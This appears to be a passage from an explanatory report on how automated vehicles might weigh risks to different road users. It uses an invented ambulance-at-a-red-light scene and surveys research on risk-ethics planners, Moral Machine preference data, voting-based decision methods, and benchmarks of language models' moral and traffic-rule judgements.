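The prototype was too slow to produce a new plan every tenth of a second. On one core of a laptop processor, it took 85 milliseconds to predict the movements of five road users and another 22 to calculate the areas they could reach. Each trajectory then took about 2.7 milliseconds: 1.1 for ordinary planning, 1.3 for estimating risk and 0.3 for assessing responsibility. At these speeds, a plan that considered 25 trajectories would take about 175 milliseconds in total, and one that considered 250 would take nearly 800.

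The ethical formula accounts for only about 0.1% of the added computation. Nearly all the rest goes to calculating collision probabilities, injuries and obstacles such as the edge of the road, which a planner designed to protect only the car's occupants would also have to do. The prototype was written in Python, a slow language, and handled one trajectory at a time. Faster planners of the same type can sample, check and score hundreds of trajectories in a few milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a lasting problem.

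### The street scene in numbers

The following figures are invented and measured in expected deaths. GO adds 0.0002 for the passenger and 0.0002 for a driver crossing the junction. SIDE adds 0.001 for each of the two firefighters. STAY has no collision risk, but it delays the patient by a minute, which adds 0.0016 by the earlier estimate.

| Option | Passenger | Crossing driver | Each firefighter | Patient | Average without patient | Average with patient |
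|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.00032 |
| GO | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 |
| SIDE | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

A planner that counts only collisions picks STAY, but it picks GO once the patient is included as a fifth person. GO is also the best option under the equality principle, with an average difference of 0.00012, compared with 0.0006 for SIDE and 0.00064 for STAY. The worst-off principle doesn't help choose between the options if somebody could die under every one of them.

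The numbers don't have to be very accurate. GO remains better than STAY as long as the harm to the patient from the delay is more than 0.0004, a quarter of the estimate.

The car can include its doubt about the officer in the same calculation. Suppose GO carries a risk of 0.00005 for the passenger and the crossing driver if the officer means this car and has stopped the cross traffic. Otherwise, the risk is 0.0008. If there is an 80% chance that he means this car, the combined risk is 0.8 × 0.00005 + 0.2 × 0.0008 = 0.0002, as in the table. With the lower estimate of 0.0006 for the patient, the car should go if it is at least two-thirds sure that he means this car. If it knows that the ambulance is empty and not on a call, it should stay.

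But adding the patient to the planner would work only if STAY included the whole expected wait. The planner looks two seconds ahead, and a two-second delay adds only about 0.00005 to the patient's risk. GO adds a combined 0.0004 to the risks of the passenger and the crossing driver, so the car would stay. A tenth of a second later, it would make the same comparison and stay again.

The maximum acceptable risk can cause a similar problem. If a limit of 10⁻⁵ applies only to collisions, GO and SIDE both exceed it, and the planner never compares their costs with the patient's. If the limit also covers the patient, all three options exceed it, so the planner compares them on risk alone and picks GO.

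GO also puts the passenger at risk for the sake of a stranger. Goodall points out that American common law generally doesn't require people to help someone in danger. One exception is when they are responsible for the danger, and a car that blocks an ambulance is at least partly responsible for the delay. Goodall also mentions the moral view that people must help when what they would lose is comparable to what the person in need would lose, but nobody has settled what "comparable" means. In this example, the passenger's risk is an eighth of the patient's.

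### Risk as other people see it

So far, all the estimates come from the car's own view of the scene. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this is not enough, because two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. One might suffer a worse injury or know less about what the other will do. For example, a driver may not know what an automated car in their blind spot will do.

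Critics of the Munich planner say it ignores differences in how badly people would be injured and in how well other people can predict the car. The criticism about injuries seems unfair, since the planner's formula gives a pedestrian a much larger change in velocity than the car. But the planner does leave out how well other people can predict the car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested three planners in 683 simulated scenarios of T-junctions, merging and highway driving. The egoistic planner minimised the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic one minimised it from everyone else's, and the collective one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the highest overall risk, because it put the car in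 much more danger without consistently reducing the risk to others more than the collective one did.

The collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap in merging traffic when others could predict the car well, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back when they could not. At an emergency scene, a car using this planner would be more careful around a firefighter who has their back to it.

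This requires the car to estimate what other people expect it to do. Methods for doing this are at an early stage, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty by hand and used the same level for everyone in a scenario. As in the Munich test, the other vehicles did not react to the car.

### Scoring reasons as well as risks

People also care about things other than collisions. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score each trajectory by how well it fits the reasons of the people it affects:

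S = B × Σ wᵢ × (Σ aᵢⱼFᵢⱼ)

*F* measures, from 0 to 1, how well the trajectory satisfies one of a person's reasons. The weights *a* rank that person's reasons, the weights *w* rank the people, and *B* penalises unequal weights.

In one example, a car is behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to feel safe and comfortable. With equal weights for all three, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured overtaking with a wide gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights sometimes caused abrupt changes in the choice.

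The factor B is supposed to stop the system from ignoring anyone, but it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same amount. If someone's weight is tiny, B lowers all the scores without changing their ranking, and if the weight is zero, every score is zero and the system can't rank the trajectories.

The framework could still be useful at an emergency scene because it can include delay. In the example, the driver's score falls the longer the car stays behind the cyclist, and a patient's score could fall in the same way while an ambulance waits. The system looks for new trajectories when the total drops below 0.7, which could prompt a new search in a car that had sat through several changes of the lights, as at Guadalupe.

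Suryana and colleagues designed the framework to evaluate trajectories from an existing planner and tested it on a single overtaking scenario. They do not say what the weights should be.

### Wrong predictions and disputed weights

A comparison of risks depends on the accuracy of its estimates. The Munich planner accounts for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not for the chance that its sensors have missed someone. Geisslinger also acknowledges that the bell-shaped predictions extend beyond the road to places a vehicle can't go, which makes collisions on the road look less likely than they are. The planner considers only collisions with the car itself, so it leaves out the risk that swerving will cause two other vehicles to hit each other.

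The choice of principles is also disputed. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, critics complained after the planner's publication that its principles can directly oppose each other and that it takes some of them out of context. For example, the philosopher John Rawls proposed the worst-off principle for the basic institutions of a society, and it's not obvious that it suits a decision about where to drive in a lane.

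Geisslinger could fairly answer that principles that never disagreed would be redundant. But this makes the weights more important, because they determine which principle prevails when two conflict. Who may choose the weights is a political question, though the test results give one reason to keep the weight on the worst-off principle low.

### The helmet objection

Even with accurate predictions, minimising harm can be unfair. Goodall notes that if a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, minimising total injury means consistently choosing the one wearing a helmet, who is likely to be hurt less. This penalises the rider who took care, and if people knew about it, they would have less reason to wear a helmet.

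Combining principles doesn't solve this. Suppose the car has a 1% chance of hitting whichever rider it steers towards, and the harm would be 0.3 with a helmet and 0.5 without. Steering towards the helmeted rider creates a risk of 0.003 instead of 0.005, so it minimises overall risk. The equality principle gives the same result because the gap between the riders' risks is smaller, and so does the worst-off principle because the worst injury is milder. The responsibility principle could reverse the choice by discounting the other rider's risk. To outweigh the difference in overall risk, the discount would have to be more than 40%, which seems a harsh penalty for riding without a helmet.

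The Munich planner avoids the problem by leaving helmets out of its injury formula, so it will sometimes cause a worse injury than necessary. The formula does include mass and whether someone is inside a vehicle, so the planner still tends to shift risk towards people in heavy vehicles. That is easier to defend, because they also endanger others more. Firefighters in protective clothing are more like the helmeted rider, and taking their clothing into account would favor driving closer to them than to the bystanders.

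## Can a machine learn from people whom to protect?

Geisslinger took the weights for the Munich planner from a survey of 247 people. A learned design uses the same idea on a larger scale. Researchers show people pairs of outcomes and ask which is better, and software then finds the weights that best fit the answers. Nobody has to write the priorities down, but the priorities depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and how they word the question.

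### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save a single pedestrian, and it rose with the number saved.

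Participants were less keen to own a car that minimises casualties. When they imagined riding in it with a relative, they rated their likelihood of buying it at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protects its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each is tempted to ride in one that puts its passengers first.

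A government could require all cars to minimise casualties, but most participants disliked the idea. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. If regulation delayed the switch to safer cars, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

Passengers in a driverless taxi don't buy the car, and may care less about its priorities than an owner would. The surveys also described certain death, whereas GO exposes the passenger in the street scene to an invented risk of 1 in 5,000. Someone who would never buy a car that would sacrifice them might accept that risk. The surveys do show that a car trained on people's moral judgements would behave very differently from one trained on their buying intentions.

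### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such judgements comes from a website that opened in June 2016, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). In each case, a car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The user clicks on the preferable outcome. A session has 13 cases, and the software draws 12 of them from about 26 million possibilities.

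The cases vary nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, legal or illegal crossing, and staying on course or swerving. Because the factors vary at the same time, a statistical analysis can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course were weak. Users' age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference and never reversed a preference.

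Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. Users in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally. A car trained on the world average might therefore follow different priorities from those of the country it drives in.

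People also prefer to save more lives when they are driving a simulated car. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) studied participants who drove a virtual car towards groups of human figures and mostly spared the larger group.

### Turning answers into a vote

The Moral Machine's original purpose was to describe people's preferences, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). Some of the same researchers then used the data to automate decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed four steps:

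1. **Collect comparisons.** They used 18.3 million from 1.3 million users, or about 14 each.
2. **Model each respondent.** An outcome has a list of features x, and the respondent has a list of weights β. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score, β·x. The model treats answers as noisy. The probability that the respondent prefers x to z is Φ(β·x − β·z), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%, and 3 gives 99.9%. The software picks the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.
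3. **Average the weights.** This happens in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
4. **Choose.** The car scores its options with the averaged weights and takes the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that if preferences follow the averaged model, the option with the highest score wins, or ties for first place, under most common voting rules, so the last step can choose that option without running a vote. The car would use the system only if it could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

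Here is an invented example with three respondents. Option A hits two people who are crossing illegally, and option B hits one person who is crossing legally.

| Respondent | Weight per person hit | Weight for hitting a legal crosser | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −3 | −2 | −6 | −5 | B |
| Ben | −3 | −2 | −6 | −5 | B |
| Cat | −1 | −4 | −2 | −5 | A |
| Average | −2.33 | −2.67 | −4.67 | −5 | A |

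Ann and Ben prefer B, and Cat prefers A. If each model voted with its own probabilities, B would get about 56% of the votes. Averaging the weights still gives A, because Cat's preference is three times as strong as Ann's or Ben's.

Such mismatches were rare in the real data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model agreed with a simulated vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These rates measure how well one model can replace 1.3 million others, not how well each of those models represents its respondent, and 14 answers are few for a model with 23 features. In a test on artificial data with 20 features and 20 voters, the method found the right winner only 74.6% of the time, even with 30 answers from each voter. Adding voters improves accuracy because some of the errors cancel out.

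Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small neural network on Moral Machine data that predicts people's choices in new scenarios with 77% accuracy. Adding a pregnant woman to a group raised the network's preference for sparing that group by about 12 percentage points, while adding a criminal lowered it by 10 and adding a homeless person lowered it by 4. Goel and colleagues traced the bias against criminals almost entirely to the first of the network's two layers. This might help engineers remove it, but someone would still have to decide which learned preferences are prejudices.

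### Moral rewards

A car can also learn by trial and error in simulation, with a moral term in its reward:

R = R_task + w × M

M might be −1 for each person hurt, and w sets how much that counts against finishing the trip. The caring coefficients described earlier work much the same way. But moral theories disagree about what belongs in M. A utilitarian would count all harm, while many duty-based theories treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it.

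*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes an agent that gives each of several moral theories a credence, the probability that the theory is right. The obvious way to combine the theories is to multiply each one's reward by its credence and add the results. This works only if the theories use a common scale. A theory that measures harm in units a million times smaller produces numbers a million times larger, which dominate the sum. It isn't clear how to convert the wrongness of breaking a duty into units of welfare.

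They therefore tried two kinds of voting. In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions, and its votes count in proportion to its credence. If there is only one decision, each theory spends its whole budget on its favourite action. A theory with 51% credence then always wins, even if little is at stake according to that theory.

Variance voting prevents tactical voting by calculating each theory's votes from its scores. A theory's vote for an action is the action's score minus the average score, divided by the typical spread of that theory's scores. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on trolley problems in small grid worlds. In one, the agent can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it hits two people, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. The table uses their scores with five people on the main track and calculates the votes as if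 the agent always faced this case.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Utilitarian vote | Duty-based vote | Result with equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Diverting ranks highest under neither theory, but it wins when each theory's credence is above 25%. Nash voting almost never produced this compromise in the experiments.

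Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option the car would never take can change its choice among the others. In the street scene, suppose the car gives 40% credence to a utilitarian theory and 60% to a duty-based theory that counts only the harm the car does by moving. With the invented risks from the previous section, and only STAY and GO to choose from, the car stays. If SIDE is added, the car goes, even though both theories rank SIDE last. Under the duty-based theory, the difference between STAY and GO is small compared with how much worse SIDE is, so that theory has less influence on the choice between them. A planner that samples hundreds of trajectories could therefore change its moral choice because a few of them are terrible.

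Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect when they added a "doomsday" option to a trolley problem. They suspect the effect may be impossible to remove, because of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It shows that no deterministic voting system can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter decides everything. They do not recommend either method for all cases. Both methods also need credences, which would have to come from the designer or a survey.

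### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

The Moral Machine's dilemmas gave users no way to say that a factor should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the answers of about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose whom a car should save, and 87.7% chose women over men. A second group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did so. The equal option was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

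The Moral Machine researchers replied that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options said whom the car would "kill" and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second study with wording less favourable to equality. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

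The reply also reported unpublished data from an optional page on the site, where 585,531 users had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. Most slider results matched the original ones, including the strong preference for the young. The exception was social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment. Each slider's starting position was based on the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, although over 99% of these users moved at least one slider.

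Under both methods, people wanted cars to save more people rather than fewer and to ignore social status. But Moral Machine users strongly favoured children, while about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and the elderly alike. A designer should be wary of training a car on a preference that depends this much on how the question is asked.

### Do preferences justify a policy?

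Even a stable preference may be wrong. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The results might reveal racial bias, but would not mean that people wanted racist cars. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that leaving race out of the data is an ethical choice, which the data cannot justify. It also points out that Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's decisions "credible" without showing that they are ethical. Grading other systems, including language models, on these dilemmas has the same problem, because a high score shows only that a system agrees with the respondents.

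Noothigattu and colleagues answer that ethicists have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, so a car needs a substitute for agreed principles. They would add legal and ethical principles over time and use the vote only where those principles give no answer. Awad and colleagues make a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. They say public preferences need not decide policy, but a government that departs from them should be ready to explain why. Germany's ethics code, for example, rejects distinctions by age, and they expect a strong backlash if a car following such a rule sacrifices children.

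The respondents were also volunteers who found a website, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to American ones, which suggests that the data aren't just noise. They add that the users probably resemble the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. But that doesn't make them representative of third parties, who share the street with the cars whether they adopt them or not.

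### How common are such dilemmas?

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and colleagues argue that driverless-car dilemmas are too contrived to be useful in practice and should not inform engineering or policy. Awad and colleagues concede that the frequency of these dilemmas is "extremely hard to estimate". Drivers who die in a crash can't report whether they had a choice, and survivors may not have noticed one. A company could get better evidence from its cars' logs by counting the situations in which every trajectory the planner considered would have hurt somebody.

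Defenders of the research say it doesn't matter much how often these cases occur. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that even very unlikely events will happen once millions of cars are on the road. That is a good reason to have a policy for such cases, but not a good reason to train a car's everyday priorities on them.

A more serious problem is that the Moral Machine's outcomes are certain, like those of the trolley problem. Noothigattu and colleagues list the lack of probabilities and degrees of harm among the limits of their data. Someone who would save five people rather than one has not said whether a car should accept a 1% risk to one person to spare five people a 0.1% risk each. The expected harm to the one person is twice the total for the five, but people might still disagree about which choice is fair.

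### Experts on an ordinary road

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated driving, 12 from universities and six from industry, about a more ordinary case. They showed the experts a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it.

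Many experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist, mainly because its makers would have programmed it to obey the law and avoid risk. But only one, the sole specialist in law, said it *should* stay there. Several others said it should overtake, because following closely could stress the cyclist, frustrate other drivers and disrupt traffic. Across the interviews, experts treated safety as non-negotiable but thought traffic rules mattered only as long as they did not conflict too much with other goals.

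The experts disagreed, however, about what safety required. One cited it as a reason to stay behind the cyclist and another as a reason to overtake. A designer who knows that safety comes first still has to decide which danger is greater, as with the ambulance and the red light. Some experts also expected the human driver to take over, which is impossible in a driverless car. Their reasons are useful, but 18 specialists, mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, have no mandate to decide for the public.

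### Nobody voted on the ambulance

None of these surveys and datasets covers blocked ambulances, fire hoses or hand signals. The Moral Machine's features are the victims' position, whether they are crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 character types, including female doctors and dogs. If a planner described the street scene with these features, STAY would have no victims, so the averaged model would count nothing against it, however many more people answered the same questions.

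Researchers could ask fewer people better questions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who all had a stake in the result. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

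A similar study for driverless cars could include ambulance crews, firefighters, police officers, passengers and local residents. Researchers might ask them whether a car should delay an ambulance by a minute or cross a red light at a 1 in 5,000 risk to its passenger. Firefighters would probably give more weight to keeping a fire hose intact than passengers would, so the averaged priorities would depend on how many people from each group the researchers invited.

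## Can language models judge an emergency scene?

One way to make a car account for fire hoses is to survey firefighters. Another is to use a language model, which has already learned from what people have written about hoses. Language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and vision-language models also learn from images. These models can learn that a flat hose may soon carry water, or that an officer facing the other way is probably waving at someone else, even though nobody wrote either fact down as a rule.

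The designs in the previous sections lacked this kind of knowledge. A rulebook depends on other software for its facts, and a model of Moral Machine answers has no feature for a hose. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar writes that he used to think technical work on machine ethics was mostly a waste of time, because no system had the perception that even basic moral skill requires. He believes the best models now have it and are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. The tests closest to an emergency scene are less encouraging, but most used smaller or older models than those Lazar has in mind.

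### What the models do in a car

Developers use vision-language models in driving software in at least two ways. At Waymo, as described earlier, a slow model provides hints about unusual scenes to a faster component that drives. In other systems, the vision-language model itself drives. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) traces this second approach from early systems that turned camera images into control signals or explanations to "vision-language-action" models, which link visual reasoning directly to driving commands. One of these, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, writes a short explanation and then produces a trajectory.

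When a language model acts as an adviser and misreads a scene, it gives a bad hint that the faster component may be able to ignore. If the model is driving, the same mistake directly affects the trajectory.

### Recognising danger around an ambulance

*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates seven kinds of encounter between an emergency vehicle and ordinary traffic. In the first two, the vehicle passes between two queues or other cars merge out of its lane. In the next four, it goes through a red light or a stop sign while other traffic is either crossing or going the same way. In the last, it uses the shoulder to turn right. The other cars follow general policies for giving way instead of fixed paths, so a car may respond late or clear the lane only partly.

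To test whether models understand risk, Zhu and colleagues made 15 videos of each kind, 105 in all. Five vision-language models labelled each video as normal, a near miss or a collision. The published percentages imply that there were 74 normal videos, 25 near misses and 6 collisions, and that the models labelled these numbers correctly:

| Model | Normal (of 74) | Near miss (of 25) | Collision (of 6) | Overall accuracy |
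|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B | 49 | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32 | 18 | 0 | 48% |
| Gemma3-12B | 9 | 19 | 0 | 27% |
| LLaVA-Llama3-8B | 0 | 24 | 0 | 23% |

The most accurate model labelled every video normal, so it missed every dangerous one. LLaVA labelled all but one of the videos as near misses. MiniCPM was the only model to identify any collisions, but only three of the 48 videos it labelled as collisions actually showed one.

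None of these models would be much use as a warning system, but they are all small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and had no special training on such videos. The test also differs from the street scene in that the camera is on the emergency vehicle, not on the car in its way, and none of the seven encounters involves a fire hose or an officer's signal. A model can also label a collision correctly without being able to identify what a car should have done to prevent it.

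More conventional driving software also had trouble. Zhu and colleagues tested seven learned programs that predict where vehicles will go over the next five seconds. The best was off by 1.88 metres on average, compared with 1.44 metres for assuming that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. The programs were trained on other datasets, which may partly explain the result. Still, a planner that relies on such predictions could misjudge the traffic when it parts for an ambulance.

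### When traffic rules conflict

The dilemma in the street scene is closer to the questions in *DriveCombo*, a benchmark co-written by staff of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, split the traffic codes of five countries into single rules, each of which permits, requires or forbids an action. They combined these rules into simulated scenes and wrote about 70,000 multiple-choice questions, some of them about giving way to emergency vehicles. The questions have five levels:

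- Level 1 involves a single rule.
- Level 2 combines fixed rules, such as signs and speed limits.
- Level 3 combines rules about other road users.
- Level 4 mixes the two types.
- Level 5 has a conflict, in which one rule requires what another forbids.

The street scene would be at level 5, because the red light forbids the car to go and the officer requires it to. For each question, a model sees four camera frames and chooses from four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. These are some of the results, in per cent:

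| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 86.9 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.5 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 55.4 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B with extra training and help | 90.3 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 78.7 | 60.2 |

GPT-5 pro scored highest on level 5 among the 14 models tested without extra training. Thirty human drivers answered a sample of 100 questions from each level and got more than 98% right.

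Poor vision explains little of the gap. When a written description replaced the images, GPT-5 pro's score at level 5 rose only to 47.4%. Lack of specific knowledge seems to explain more. The small Qwen model beat every untrained model at every level after it was trained on the benchmark's own rules and questions, prompted to reason step by step, and given relevant rules to consult. The 14 models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't set a limit for the much stronger models of late 2026.

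A carmaker could also give the model the relevant rule while it drives. Ma, Xiao and Jiang tested this with 5,053 questions about six countries. Turning right on red, for example, is generally illegal in Japan but usually legal in the United States, so the model had to work out the country from clues such as signs and number plates. Open models' accuracy on this kind of task varied by tens of percentage points between countries, mostly because they didn't know the local rule. Supplying the rule closed much of the gap, but accuracy fell sharply when the rule was the wrong one or was part of a long document covering several countries.

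This suggests a risk in giving a car a manual on emergency scenes. A model that has just read "never cross a fire hose" might stop at one that the crew has drained and is waving cars over.

### Agreement with the public

Traffic law specifies what a driver should do when an officer is directing traffic at a red light, but not how much risk to a passenger is acceptable to save a patient a minute. Researchers have therefore also compared language models' moral choices with people's.

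Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations up to 10,000 dilemmas built from the Moral Machine's nine factors. For each configuration, Takemoto calculated how strongly each factor affected the choice and compared the nine results with the human averages:

D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Here m is the effect of a factor on the model, h is its average effect on people, and D is the overall distance between them. Larger models were closer to people, with D roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, and the difference was greatest for small models. According to the fitted formula, reasoning brings a model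 with one billion parameters about 30% closer but makes almost no difference at 500 billion.

A small distance from the human averages shows that a model has learned what Moral Machine users tended to prefer, such as saving more people rather than fewer. This is some evidence that its priorities would not be bizarre, but not that they would be right. A model with a distance of zero would share the users' bias towards people of high social status. The averages also come mostly from Western users. Because every outcome in the dilemmas is certain, agreement does not show how a model would compare a small risk of a crash with a delay to an ambulance.

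Results on other dilemmas are weaker. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 trolley cases, some classic and others absurd, from a website where the public has cast more than 100 million votes. Without moral instructions, even the models that agreed most with voters matched the majority only 59% of the time. Voters split almost evenly on several cases, so disagreeing with the majority is not always a mistake.

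Ding and colleagues then repeated the cases with nine different moral instructions. The models pulled the lever 82% of the time when told to follow utilitarianism and 31% when told to be loyal to family. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a model told to apply a different theory should give different answers. But the models also accepted bribes 75% of the time under the family instruction, compared with zero under most other instructions. A developer who adds a sensible-sounding sentence about protecting passengers could likewise change decisions the sentence wasn't meant to affect.

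### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason and may then fail when the details change. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. The paper was published in *Nature* by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them *because of* the morally relevant considerations. This makes competence a better guide to what the model will do next.

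One difficulty is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the facsimile problem. Another is that moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations, mixed in with details that don't matter.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models identify the morally relevant details of a case. Six models and a group of lay people answered five questions about short moral cases: which features matter, how much they matter, why they matter, what to conclude, and what further information they would need. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. In the first experiment, which used published cases, no model did worse than the lay people on any question, and GPT-4o did better than they did on four of the five.

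The second experiment used 12 new cases with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details left in. Three of the six models now did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. The largest gap was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose statistical score implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. This difference is real but modest, and the comparison was demanding because Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of several human answers to each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people, which suggests that the judges may have been unable to recognise expert reasoning.

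A street is more like the second experiment, because nothing marks the hose as important or the shop signs as irrelevant. Few researchers test models this way. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Only one made models pick out the relevant details from a raw stream of information, only five used anything other than text, and only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. A car needs that last ability when it can't tell whom an officer is waving at.

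*MoReBench* (2025) has the most detailed scoring of models' reasoning so far. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, with at least 20 for each scenario. A criterion might be that the reasoning mentions a particular person's interests. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (a critical flaw) to +3 (critically important). A language model then checks which criteria another model's reasoning meets.

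The 14 models tested on *MoReBench* satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal recommendations. On the criteria about integrating different considerations and making reasonable trade-offs, which a car would have to do to weigh a patient against a passenger, the scores in the paper's table average only 48%. Even good reasoning written by experts scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1 overall, so full marks are not a realistic standard. *MoReBench* scores showed almost no correlation with scores in mathematics or coding, so a carmaker can't assume that a model that excels at those is also good at moral trade-offs.

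Researchers draw different conclusions from results like these. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the models' failures as a reason not to credit them with robust moral competence. Lazar, who co-wrote the study with the noisy cases, was more impressed by the models a year later and complained that recent papers concentrate on their limitations. Both views could be right, because a model may reason better than most people on average and still fail in ways that most people would not.

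### From an answer to a manoeuvre

A model has to judge the scene quickly as well as correctly. Even the fastest of the general-purpose models that drove the Toyota Corolla typically took about five seconds per command, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time. A few seconds of delay matter much less if the car is already stopped at a red light. The greater danger then is that the officer stops waving, or a firefighter steps in front of the car, before the model responds.

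A carmaker can use a smaller model to save time, but small models were furthest from human preferences in Takemoto's study. They also gained most from reasoning at length, which takes up some of the time saved. Takemoto gave the reasoning models only half as many dilemmas because they took so long.

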